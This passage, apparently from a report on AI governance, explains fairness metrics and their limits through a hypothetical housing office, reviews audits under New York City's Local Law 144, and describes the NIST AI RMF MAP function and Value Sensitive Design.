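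Comparing selection rates separately by sex and by race can also miss disparities between groups defined by both. For example, if 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 30 Black women, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 30 white men are selected, then women, men, Black applicants and white applicants all have a selection rate of 40 per cent. The ratios by sex and by race are both 1.00, but the ratio for Black women compared with Black men is 0.60.

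Small samples are again a problem when assessors examine such intersections. Two sexes and seven racial categories make 14 groups, and some may contain only a few people. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. With 14 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51 per cent even if the process treats everybody alike. An assessor can tighten the threshold to compensate, but that makes a real disparity in a small group harder to detect. Collecting more data helps if the office has time to wait for it.

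### The housing office

In the housing office, women get fewer offers of sought-after flats (problem 2). The audit of the scoring tool missed this because the scores were equal. An assessor can find it by comparing the officers' decisions, if the data distinguish sought-after flats from the others.

| | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flats | 480 offers from 4,000 applications (12%) | 240 from 2,000 (12%) | 1.00 |
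| Sought-after flats | 60 from 1,000 (6%) | 270 from 3,000 (9%) | 0.67 |
| All flats | 540 from 5,000 (10.8%) | 510 from 5,000 (10.2%) | 1.06 |

Overall, women appear to do slightly better than men because 80 per cent of their applications are for ordinary flats, where everyone's chances are higher, compared with 40 per cent of the men's. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox. If women had been offered sought-after flats at the same rate as men, they would have received 90 offers instead of 60.

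Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If women and men had the same underlying rate for sought-after flats, a gap this large would occur about three times in a thousand. With a tenth as many applications and the same percentages, it would occur about a third of the time, so the office could not conclude much from the ratio of 0.67. The test treats every application as independent, so if a few people submitted many applications each, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

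Comparing men and women within each type of flat can understate the disparity. Men made three times as many applications for sought-after flats as women did. If officers had been advising women to apply for ordinary ones, the comparison would treat the result of that advice as the women's own choice. The figures also do not explain why officers make fewer offers to women. Perhaps the sought-after flats suit certain household sizes. To check, the assessor would have to compare applicants with similar households or ask the officers.

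Problem 3, the people without internet access who never apply, cannot appear in any of these ratios because every rate has applications in its denominator. An assessor would need an outside benchmark, such as a survey of households that qualify for social housing. Galdón-Clavell used a labour force survey in this way for a public employment agency in Barcelona. If people over 75 made up 15 per cent of qualifying households in the city but 4 per cent of applicants, the office would know that something was keeping them away, but not whether it was the online form, a lack of publicity or a preference for staying put.

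Finding problem 1 depends on what the office records. Suppose 8 per cent of both women's and men's applications include foreign documents, and the tool gives a seriously wrong score to 30 per cent of those applications and 5 per cent of the rest. The error rate is then 7 per cent for each sex, so an assessment by sex shows no difference. Recording nationality would help only partly, because a citizen born abroad may have a foreign birth certificate. The office would have to record where the documents came from, and someone would have to read a sample of them to establish the correct scores.

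The other problems may affect every group equally. If officers skip everyone's files on busy days (problem 4), no applicant gets a reason for a refusal (problem 5), and no log shows whether a human reviewed the refusal (problem 6), there may be no gap between groups to measure. The disparate impact ratio could then be 1.00 even though the office treats every applicant badly.

### Construct validity

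An offer of a flat is an imperfect measure of how well the office serves somebody, since some flats are much better than others. This is a problem of construct validity. A construct is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as need, merit or creditworthiness. Analysts have to record a substitute, and construct validity is how well the substitute captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach applied this idea to algorithmic fairness in 2021, arguing, in Rismani and colleagues' summary, that common fairness metrics often conflate the construct with the way analysts measure it.

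A fairness assessment can repeat a model's mistake of using the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, as the health care model studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019 shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups each have 100 patients, 40 of them seriously ill. Group B has less access to care and spends less on it. The care programme accepts patients whose predicted costs exceed a threshold, and 40 patients in group A and 20 in group B have costs that high. A model that predicts cost perfectly will admit exactly those patients.

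An assessor who accepts high cost as the true outcome will find no false positives or false negatives in either group, so the model will satisfy equalised odds and, with a PPV of 1.00 in both groups, predictive parity. It fails demographic parity, with a ratio of 0.50, but the vendor can reply that group B has fewer high-need patients and cite the cost data as proof. The model misses at least 20 of the 40 seriously ill patients in group B, which the assessor can discover only with a separate measure of health, such as diagnoses or test results.

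Kroll and colleagues add that the developers of the real model were explicitly concerned about bias. They failed to see that their choice of proxy hid it. Extra fairness metrics would not have helped much if they had all used the same cost data.

Even demographic parity, which doesn't use true outcomes, relies on some measure of what people receive. In the housing office, the ratio is 1.06 if all offers count equally and 0.67 if only the better flats count. An assessor who asked applicants which offers they wanted would choose the relevant measure sooner than one who started from the office's database.

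### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, requires some employers to obtain fairness assessments of the automated tools they use in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

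The law requires only a narrow assessment, which it calls a "bias audit". For tools that select candidates, auditors calculate the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For tools that assign scores, they calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. They then divide each rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get an "impact ratio", which is the same measure as the disparate impact ratio. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and continue to use the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which uses the law as its case study, notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

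#### How many employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to look for the required documents as a job seeker might. In autumn 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and follow-up emails, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study does not show whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a published audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, meaning that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Two companies could use the same software and have different duties because their managers give the score different weight. An employer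 without a published audit might not use such a tool, might consider it exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, because a ratio below 0.80 could help somebody sue under federal discrimination law. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for not complying, but a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups. Nobody outside the company knows why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

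#### What the published audits contain

In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53 per cent of these had at least one ratio below 0.80. This percentage counts audits rather than ratios, and one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, of which only one needs to be low for the audit to be counted. Their collection was also larger and ran a year later. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, which supports the case for checking intersections.

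Missing data make many of the reassuring ratios doubtful. Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

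s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

The lower limit on a group's selection rate assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that they all belong to the group and that the tool selected them all. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and 20 more applicants did not give their sex. The reported ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. The women's true rate could be anywhere from 45/120 to 65/120, so with the men's rate held at 50 per cent, the ratio could be as low as 0.75 or as high as 1.08.

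If the applicants with missing data all belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues made this assumption deliberately extreme and acknowledge that it is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Some audits lacked data for more applicants than they included, and one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

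The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20 per cent of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. There is a statistical case for the exclusion, because a ratio based on four people means little, but the smallest groups may never appear in any audit as a result, however many years of data accumulate.

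The median cut-off raises a question of construct validity, because employers rarely interview exactly the top half of their applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the official ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and report the thresholds employers actually use.

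The data may not come from the employer that publishes the audit. Auditors can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. Auditors can also use test data when there are too few real records. About 16 per cent of the reports did so, and in one the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit did not measure the tool's fairness.

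#### Enforcement since 2023

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and initially relied on complaints to do so. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective. DLA Piper reports that the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff called the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls were misrouted. A lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance, because candidates seldom know that a tool has scored them and those who did could easily fail to reach the department.

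The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. More inspections could fix missing or defective reports, but the department would still be enforcing only a duty to measure and publish disparities, not a limit on them.

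### The case for measuring anyway

Defenders of fairness metrics can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a flawed number is better than none. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination usually knows only their own case, while rates for thousands of applicants make a pattern visible. A ratio also gives people a calculation to dispute, which a manager's assurance that the process is fair does not. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the New York audits in such detail only because employers had published figures.

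Fairness measurements can also be evidence in court. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. A claimant will probably need selection rates to prove that effect. A new Connecticut law allows courts to consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they assess a discrimination claim, so careful measurement can also help the employer's defence.

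This legal value also discourages employers from publishing. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability if they disclosed their results. A safe harbour might produce more honest reports, but it could also take away the claimant's best evidence. Gerchick and colleagues would instead require employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency to keep all the audits in one public place. That would make it harder to withhold an unfavourable result, though employers could still avoid the duty by deciding that their tool was exempt.

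The housing office case is a strong argument for measurement because one table shows a disparity that appears in neither the scores nor the overall offer rates. A tenants' group with those figures could ask why 1,000 applications from women led to 60 offers of sought-after flats, when they would have led to 90 at the men's rate. The office would have to explain the disparity or change how its officers make offers.

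## The MAP function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The assessor found the disparity in sought-after flats only because they knew that some flats are much better than others and that officers choose who gets them. An organisation writes down such facts in the MAP function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ideally before it tests anything.

NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out four functions. GOVERN covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, division of responsibilities and attitude to risk. The other three usually concern one AI system. In MAP, a team describes the system's context and possible effects. In MEASURE, it tests and monitors the risks, and in MANAGE, it decides which risks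 to deal with and how. Organisations may apply the functions in any order and use only the items that suit them, though NIST expects most to start with MAP once GOVERN is in place.

One reason NIST gives for mapping is that people who work on one part of a system often can't see or control the rest. A developer's early choice of objective changes how the system behaves, and the deployment setting changes how that behaviour affects people. A decision at one stage can therefore undo careful work at another.

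### What a team writes down

MAP has five categories: context (MAP 1); the type of system (MAP 2); its benefits, costs and oversight (MAP 3); its components (MAP 4); and its impacts (MAP 5). NIST divides them into 18 subcategories.

| Item | What the team records |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | The system's purpose, setting and users, the laws and norms that apply, its possible good and bad effects, and the team's assumptions |
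| 1.2 | Who took part in the mapping, and their range of disciplines, backgrounds and experience |
| 1.3 | The organisation's mission and its goals for the technology |
| 1.4 | The business value or business use of the system |
| 1.5 | How much risk the organisation will accept |
| 1.6 | What the system must do, for example respect its users' privacy |
| 2.1 | The task and the technical method, such as a classifier or a recommender |
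| 2.2 | The limits of the system's knowledge, and how people will use and oversee its output |
| 2.3 | The design of tests and data collection, including whether the data measure the right thing |
| 3.1 | The expected benefits |
| 3.2 | The expected costs of errors, in money and otherwise |
| 3.3 | The scope within which the organisation will use the system |
| 3.4 | How the people who operate the system become proficient |
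| 3.5 | How people will oversee the system, and how well that oversight works |
| 4.1 | How the organisation looks for technical and legal risks in each component, including other companies' software and data |
| 4.2 | The organisation's controls on those components |
| 5.1 | The likelihood and size of each impact |
| 5.2 | Who keeps in touch with the relevant people after launch, and how the team uses their feedback |

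Each item describes a finished state, for example that the team understands and has documented the system's purpose. NIST's online companion, the Playbook, helps teams reach these states. Its chapter on this function, *Map*, gives each item an explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and a reading list.

The suggestions for MAP 1.1 include looking for alternatives that use no AI, which guards against the solutionism trap. The reading list includes the paper by Selbst and colleagues that described the trap. The suggestions also include tracing how a change in the model affects later decisions, such as how many candidates get a job interview. Under MAP 1.3, the team should look for hidden incentives that might lead to harm. For instance, a housing office that publishes its average processing time gives officers a reason to skip files.

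Under MAP 2.2, NIST warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and suggests testing people and the system together in conditions close to real use. For construct validity (MAP 2.3), the team lists each construct, such as "hireability" or "criminality", with the data that will stand in for it. In the health care case, a doctor who read such a list might have objected to using cost as a measure of illness.

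MAP 3.2 comes with four questions: who could be harmed, what else could be harmed, when, and how. If the answers aren't obvious, the team should put the questions to outsiders and to communities that the system may affect. For MAP 3.3, the Playbook recommends a narrow scope where possible. It is much easier to map the risks of a chatbot that gives template answers along a fixed path than those of an open-ended chatbot on the internet, which has many more uses.

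MAP 3.5 requires the team to define, document and assess its oversight process, and a hurried team could overlook the assessment. A written policy requiring an officer to review every refusal defines and documents oversight, but does not show whether it works. The Playbook suggests testing oversight under conditions like those of real use, and again after any major change.

MAP 4 matters most to organisations that buy their tools, because a vendor may accept risks that its customer would not. The deployer should read the vendor's audit reports, test results, contract terms and update schedules, and list all the outside software and data in the product. NIST also recommends treating a supplier that prevents or hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. If the housing tool's vendor refused to show the text that its software extracts from documents, the office could record the refusal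 as a warning, although it would not show whether the software was accurate.

To estimate the likelihood and size of an impact under MAP 5.1, a team can draw on the system's expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. The scale may be as simple as red, amber and green. The rating can then depend on how the team words each entry. The housing tool gives a seriously wrong score to 30 per cent of applications with foreign documents, but to only 7 per cent of all applications. If the office knows these figures and rates any error rate above 20 per cent as red, an entry for "wrong scores on foreign documents" would be red, but a single entry for "wrong scores" would not.

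### The go/no-go decision

After MAP, a team should know enough to inform what NIST calls an initial go/no-go decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The organisation makes a second decision in MANAGE, when it also has test results and can ask whether the system achieves its purpose.

The Playbook ties the first decision to the risk tolerance in MAP 1.5. The organisation sets a maximum risk, above which it will not deploy the system or will retire it early, and compares the estimates from MAP 5.1 with that maximum. NIST adds that the decision may take stakeholder feedback into account but should be independent of stakeholders' financial or reputational interests. If the risks are prohibitively hard to map, the organisation may consider that a reason not to proceed.

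The result can turn on a fact about working habits. Suppose the housing office decides that at most 2 per cent of applications may end in a decision based on a seriously wrong score. The tool produces such scores for 7 per cent of applications. Managers believe that officers read the files and correct four out of five of these errors, which leaves 1.4 per cent, and the office goes ahead. But half of all applications arrive on busy days, when officers read nothing and correct nothing. The true figure is the average of 1.4 and 7 per cent:

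(1.4% + 7%) ÷ 2 = 4.2%

With 10,000 applications, 420 decisions would be based on wrong scores, instead of the 140 the managers expected, and 420 is more than twice the office's limit. Whether the tool passes depends on whether anyone told the mapping team about busy days.

NIST does not set the risk tolerance. An office that discovered the figure of 4.2 per cent could raise its tolerance to 5 per cent and carry on, and the applicants who bear the risk might never know. The advice about independence is meant to prevent this, but the manager who has already signed the contract often has the most influence over the decision. Stopping at that point is harder for an office to accept than not starting.

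### Finding harms that nobody has thought of

MAP 5.1 calls for the likelihood and size "of each identified impact" but does not prescribe a procedure for identifying impacts. NIST states that the framework's actions are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence of steps. Two teams could work through all 18 MAP items for the same system and produce different lists of harms, and a reader could not tell from the framework which list was more complete.

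The Playbook partly fills this gap. It suggests methods such as interviews, ethnography (studying people in their own surroundings), red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and Value Sensitive Design. Some of these have their own procedures, but the Playbook mostly names them in a line, so the team has to learn them elsewhere. Its four questions about who, what, when and how are more useful for describing a harm the team already suspects than for finding an unsuspected one, because they don't direct the team to examine each decision or each handover of information in turn.

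This approach is defensible because NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and a procedure detailed enough for a hospital might be useless to a bank. NIST also concedes that anticipating negative impacts is difficult. A team that knows a good discovery method can use it within MAP and record the results there. Teams that know of no such method are at a disadvantage, and they are likely to include many small public offices.

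Without a set procedure, the results depend heavily on whom the team talks to. MAP 5.2 loosely calls for regular engagement with "relevant AI actors". NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) uses an OECD definition of AI actors as those who play an active role in the life of an AI system, which hardly describes an applicant for a flat. NIST writes "relevant AI actors, including affected communities" elsewhere in the framework, but not in MAP 5.2. A housing office could satisfy a literal reading of MAP 5.2 with a monthly call to the vendor. The Playbook, however, recommends engaging groups who may have experienced effects that the developers don't know about.

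### How an omission reaches MEASURE

MEASURE 2, which covers evaluating a system for trustworthy characteristics, has thirteen items, and eight of them contain the phrase "as identified in the map function". Those eight cover safety, security, transparency and accountability, privacy, fairness, environmental impact, the interpretation of output, and how the system and its components behave in use. Under MEASURE 1.1, the team also chooses metrics for the risks listed in MAP, starting with the most significant. In MANAGE, the team plans responses to the high-priority risks that were identified in MAP.

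An omission in MAP can therefore carry over into the tests. Suppose the housing office's map lists only one risk to fairness between the sexes, that the tool scores women lower than men. For MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, the team compares the scores, finds them equal and documents the result. The team has done what the item requires, but it has not compared offers of sought-after flats, where the ratio is 0.67, because nobody wrote down that officers' choices could also be unfair.

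NIST did provide ways to correct a poor map. NIST describes the whole process as iterative and expects organisations to keep applying MAP as the context changes. Several items provide for learning about risks later:

- MEASURE 1.3 brings in assessors who did not build the system, and has the team consult affected communities as necessary.
- MEASURE 3.1 covers unanticipated and emerging risks as well as known ones.
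- MEASURE 3.3 gives end users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes.
- MANAGE 2.3 has the organisation follow a procedure when it discovers a previously unknown risk.

Under MEASURE 1.1, the team also documents risks that it will not or cannot measure, which keeps a risk on record even when there is no metric for it. A team that suspects the online form deters some people can record the suspicion even if it has no data on them. But the team cannot record a risk that it missed entirely during MAP.

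The other safeguards do not depend on the original map in the same way, and an organisation that used them all would have a fair chance of correcting it. But they vary in how well they suit a given harm. An appeals process might reveal a misread birth certificate, if the applicant learned of the error. It would probably not reveal the disparity in sought-after flats, because applicants do not see one another's offers. An outside assessor with access to the offer data could find that disparity. Organisations may choose which items to use, so one that is short of money could run the fairness test in MEASURE 2.11 and leave out the appeals process and the outside assessor.

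The framework's wording cannot show whether this happens often in practice. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST left evaluations of the framework to its future activities and encouraged users to check periodically whether it had improved their risk management. A good evaluation of MAP would compare the harms a team listed with those that later came to light, rather than count completed documents, which would show only that teams had filled them in.

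### The revision, the profiles and "super intelligence"

As of August 2026, NIST was still revising version 1.0 of the framework and planned to update the Playbook afterwards. One reason for the revision, according to a notice NIST added to the executive summary, is that the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

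The notice names the subjects but not the passages, so the MAP passages identified here are inferences from the wording. The clearest candidate is MAP 1.2, which says that the people who establish context should "reflect demographic diversity" as well as a range of expertise. MAP 1.1 ends its list of those a system may affect with "the planet", which an editor could read as a reference to climate. None of MAP's 18 items mentions misinformation. Outside MAP, the heading of GOVERN 3 refers to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MEASURE 2.12 concerns environmental impact.

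Removing "the planet" would make little difference to a housing office. Removing demographic diversity could matter more, because MAP depends heavily on what the team already knows. A team member who has tried to register for housing with a foreign birth certificate might think of testing the document reader when colleagues would not. The rest of MAP 1.2 would still call for several disciplines and broad experience of users, which an office could use as reasons to look for that person.

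NIST also writes profiles that apply the framework to one technology or setting. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and proposed another for critical infrastructure in April 2026. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists systems that the new profile might cover, including plant monitoring, autonomous vehicles and software agents that respond to cyberattacks. It emphasises predictable behaviour, safe failure and resistance to attack, and asks operators to submit use cases and report gaps in existing guidance and points of confusion. The profile is meant to help operators turn their needs into requirements for their suppliers.

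These priorities suit a power station better than a housing office, but an organisation can write its own profile. The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for a description of the system, its capabilities and the expected conditions of use. It distinguishes a "current" profile, which describes existing risks and safeguards, from a "target" profile, which sets long-range goals. In the housing office, the target profile could state that an officer reads every file before a refusal, while the current profile would have to record that nobody checks the files now.

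According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 under which federal agencies are to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By the next day NIST had rewritten a programme page to refer to "SI" almost throughout, but the contact details still named the "NIST AI RMF Team". The menu of NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated the same day, also kept the name "AI Risk Management Framework". The new term has since appeared in new work, such as a draft report on attacks against machine learning that NIST (2026) released on 9 November.

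The framework still had its name at the end of September, but the revised version may appear under a different one. The change could confuse readers, because "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A tool that ranks housing applications does not fit that definition, though what a team has to document about it under MAP would stay the same.

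### The housing office

MAP contains questions relevant to all six of the office's problems. The table pairs each problem with an item that could lead a team to it and a person who might know the answer.

| Problem | Where it could come up in MAP | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Less accurate scores for foreign documents | Limits of the system (2.2), suitability of the data (2.3) | The vendor, or an advice service for migrants |
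| 2. Fewer sought-after flats for women | Possible effects on groups (1.1) | Perhaps nobody, until someone compares the offers |
| 3. People without internet access never apply | Setting and effects on communities (1.1) | Librarians and charities that help people with forms |
| 4. Officers accept the ranking on busy days | Use of the output (2.2), oversight (3.5) | The officers |
| 5. No reasons and no way to correct a file | System requirements (1.6), costs of errors (3.2) | Refused applicants |
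| 6. Nobody checks that human review takes place | Assessment of oversight (3.5) | Whoever keeps the office's records |

A mapping team made up of the head of IT, a lawyer and the vendor's account manager can fill in every item within a week. They describe the ranking, record the promise of human review, list applicants as the people affected, and rate the risk of error as amber on the vendor's advice. All of this may be true as far as they know. But none of them has sat at an officer's desk on a busy Monday or heard from a refused applicant, so their documents could be complete in form and contain only hints of the six problems.

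A second team includes two housing officers and invites a librarian, a migrants' advice service and some refused applicants. It has a good chance of learning about problems 1, 3 and 5. The officers could also tell it about problem 4, if they trust that they will not lose their jobs for answering honestly. To find problem 6, the team only needs to request the review log, provided that someone treats the word "assessed" in MAP 3.5 as an instruction to check.

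Problem 2 would remain difficult even for this team, because the officers may not know that they offer women fewer sought-after flats, and the applicants cannot tell either. The team could still record in the map that officers choose the flats and that the choice might be unfair to some groups. A fairness test under MEASURE 2.11 would then have to cover the offers as well as the scores.

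## Value Sensitive Design

NIST's Playbook suggests Value Sensitive Design to help teams find effects they have not thought of. Batya Friedman and others at the University of Washington have developed the method since the 1990s, and designers have applied it to web browsers, medical implants and, more recently, AI. Those who use it judge a design by human values as well as by reliability and efficiency. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", and are mainly concerned with what matters morally. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* notes that values are more than preferences. An applicant for social housing may prefer a flat with a balcony, but if she wants to know why the office turned her down, the issue is how an authority ought to treat people.

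### Three kinds of investigation

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a technology will affect, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, they study the people and the setting through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In a technical investigation, they examine how the features of an existing technology help or hinder a value, or they design new features to support it.

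In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) used an early case about cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, to study informed consent. They divided this value into five parts. A person must receive the relevant information, understand it, be free to refuse, be capable of deciding, and have a way to agree or decline. A designer can check a browser against each part. For example, a browser that silently accepts every cookie fails the first because it doesn't inform the user.

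Whether people understand what they are told is an empirical question. In a related study, researchers asked web users to draw a "secure connection". One drew information encrypted as it crossed the web, while another drew a protective box around a particular place on it. A designer who had assumed that everybody understood the phrase would have to explain it better and test the new explanation. Designers can therefore return from one kind of investigation to another, and they may start with any of the three.

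Designers can also change the rules around a technology. When a team at a large software company was designing a shared store of knowledge and code, employees worried about their reputations. The team added technical features such as anonymous posts and also worked on management policy, including whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. Neither change would have been enough alone if, for example, managers had rewarded only signed contributions.

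### Tools for finding people and values

Friedman and colleagues describe 14 tools, the most basic of which is stakeholder analysis. It covers both direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never interact with it. Researchers analysing a phone app for bus passengers, for instance, identified the drivers as important indirect stakeholders. The designers list the groups, note how each might benefit or suffer, and give reasons for including them. Friedman and colleagues consider the reasons for leaving a group out equally important.

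Value scenarios are short stories about a technology in use. Ordinary design scenarios tend to cover one user and one feature, but value scenarios also cover indirect stakeholders, long-term use and the effects of widespread adoption. A scenario about the housing tool might take place five years after launch, when every city in the region has bought it. A man whose birth certificate the tool misreads now gets a low score wherever he applies, so he can no longer escape the error by moving. Researchers can write the scenarios themselves or ask stakeholders to write them. In one project, researchers learned what mattered to homeless young people from scenarios the young people wrote about mobile phones and safety.

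The Envisioning Cards are a set of 32 cards for design meetings. Each has a title and a picture on one side and a short exercise on the other. The exercises cover four themes: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (how far the technology spreads). A team can use the cards in an hour, but the results are limited to what the participants know or can imagine.

When stakeholders want different things, designers can use value dams and flows. They first remove any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams). They then favour the remaining options that a good percentage find appealing (the flows).

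### A recruitment tool for Wikipedia

In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), Zhu, Yu and colleagues adapted the method to algorithms and tried it on Wikipedia. Volunteers there form WikiProjects, groups that improve the articles on a subject such as medicine or military history. The number of projects had peaked at about 2,157, but only 506 were active in July 2017. The team wanted to build a tool to recommend new members to the projects.

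The team identified three stakeholders: the newcomers, the project organisers, and Wikipedia as a whole. Earlier research had covered the newcomers and Wikipedia, so the team surveyed only the organisers. They posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied.

The replies revealed two conflicts. Organisers tended to prefer experienced editors, but Wikipedia was losing beginners and needed to keep them. Some organisers also wanted people who had edited articles on their subject, although research showed that newcomers with personal ties to members did well too. The organisers insisted on choosing and inviting people themselves, and one objected to a tool that would "coldly spam invites by algorithm".

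The team therefore ruled out automatic invitations. They built four algorithms, two that matched editors to projects by interest and two that matched them by relationships. They ranked beginners (5 to 99 edits) separately from more experienced newcomers (100 to 999 edits), because the experienced editors might have crowded out the beginners in a single list. Before launch they published their research plan on Wikipedia's forums, and organisers took part only if they signed up.

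Organisers received four batches of recommendations over six months and commented on each. After the first batch, they complained that the tool had recommended vandals, so the team filtered out editors with blocks, bans or warnings. The team also rewrote the explanations and withdrew two algorithms whose logic had confused people. After the second batch, the team raised the threshold for a match. One algorithm, which had accepted any recent edit on the project's subject, now required five in the previous month. The team also brought back one of the withdrawn algorithms with a clearer explanation.

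Zhu and colleagues then evaluated whether the community accepted the tool, whether its recommendations were good, and what effect it had. The sixteen organisers who actively used it received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations, at similar rates to experienced newcomers (34 per cent) and beginners (32 per cent). Newcomers usually edit less over time. From one week to the next, edits within the project fell by 19 per cent among invited experienced newcomers and by 62 per cent among suitable experienced newcomers who received no message. Invited beginners did no better than uninvited ones.

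The invitations may not explain the difference, because organisers chose whom to invite and may have picked the people most likely to stay. When the researchers invited a random selection of suitable newcomers, they found no effect. They also did not build a second tool in the conventional way for comparison, so the study cannot show how much the method contributed. Consultation did change the product, since the manual invitations and the filter for vandals both came from organisers' comments.

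The team consulted the organisers much more closely than the newcomers, whom it at first knew only from the literature. One newcomer responded to an invitation by saying they could not find the project page. Talking to a few newcomers before launch might have revealed this problem.

### Design processes and toolkits for AI

Other researchers have since written step-by-step processes for designing AI responsibly. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot screened 593 papers for their 2024 critical review, *Designing value-sensitive AI*, and found only six such processes, plus a seventh through a web search. They asked whether each process covered every phase of design, gave practical guidance, included the three investigations, drew values from stakeholders, and checked prototypes against those values.

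None of the seven processes did all of this. Only two, including Zhu and colleagues' process, had a stage for checking prototypes, and only two gave enough practical guidance. The processes from Microsoft and the consultancy PwC started from a fixed list of values, perhaps to save time and money. Zhu and colleagues covered every phase but explained little about how to identify stakeholders or learn their values. Sadek and colleagues also criticise the processes for a lack of real-world testing, but this seems unfair to the Wikipedia project, which was in use for six months.

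A toolkit might supply the missing guidance. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, argue that Value Sensitive Design is compatible with these toolkits and would improve them. They held four workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers to link the method's values to those of responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency. Such a group can judge whether a toolkit makes sense to its users, but not whether it protects the people the AI will be used on.

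Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, built a toolkit for the earliest stage of design, when designers are still deciding what to make. It has 24 cards that pair values with possible harms, and a library of AI capabilities, such as forecasting or detecting. Thirty designers watched videos of the first version and, on a seven-point scale, gave it an average of 6.47 for usefulness but 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Twenty-six disliked having to leave their usual software, and 21 objected to sliders for scoring values, including one who asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6.

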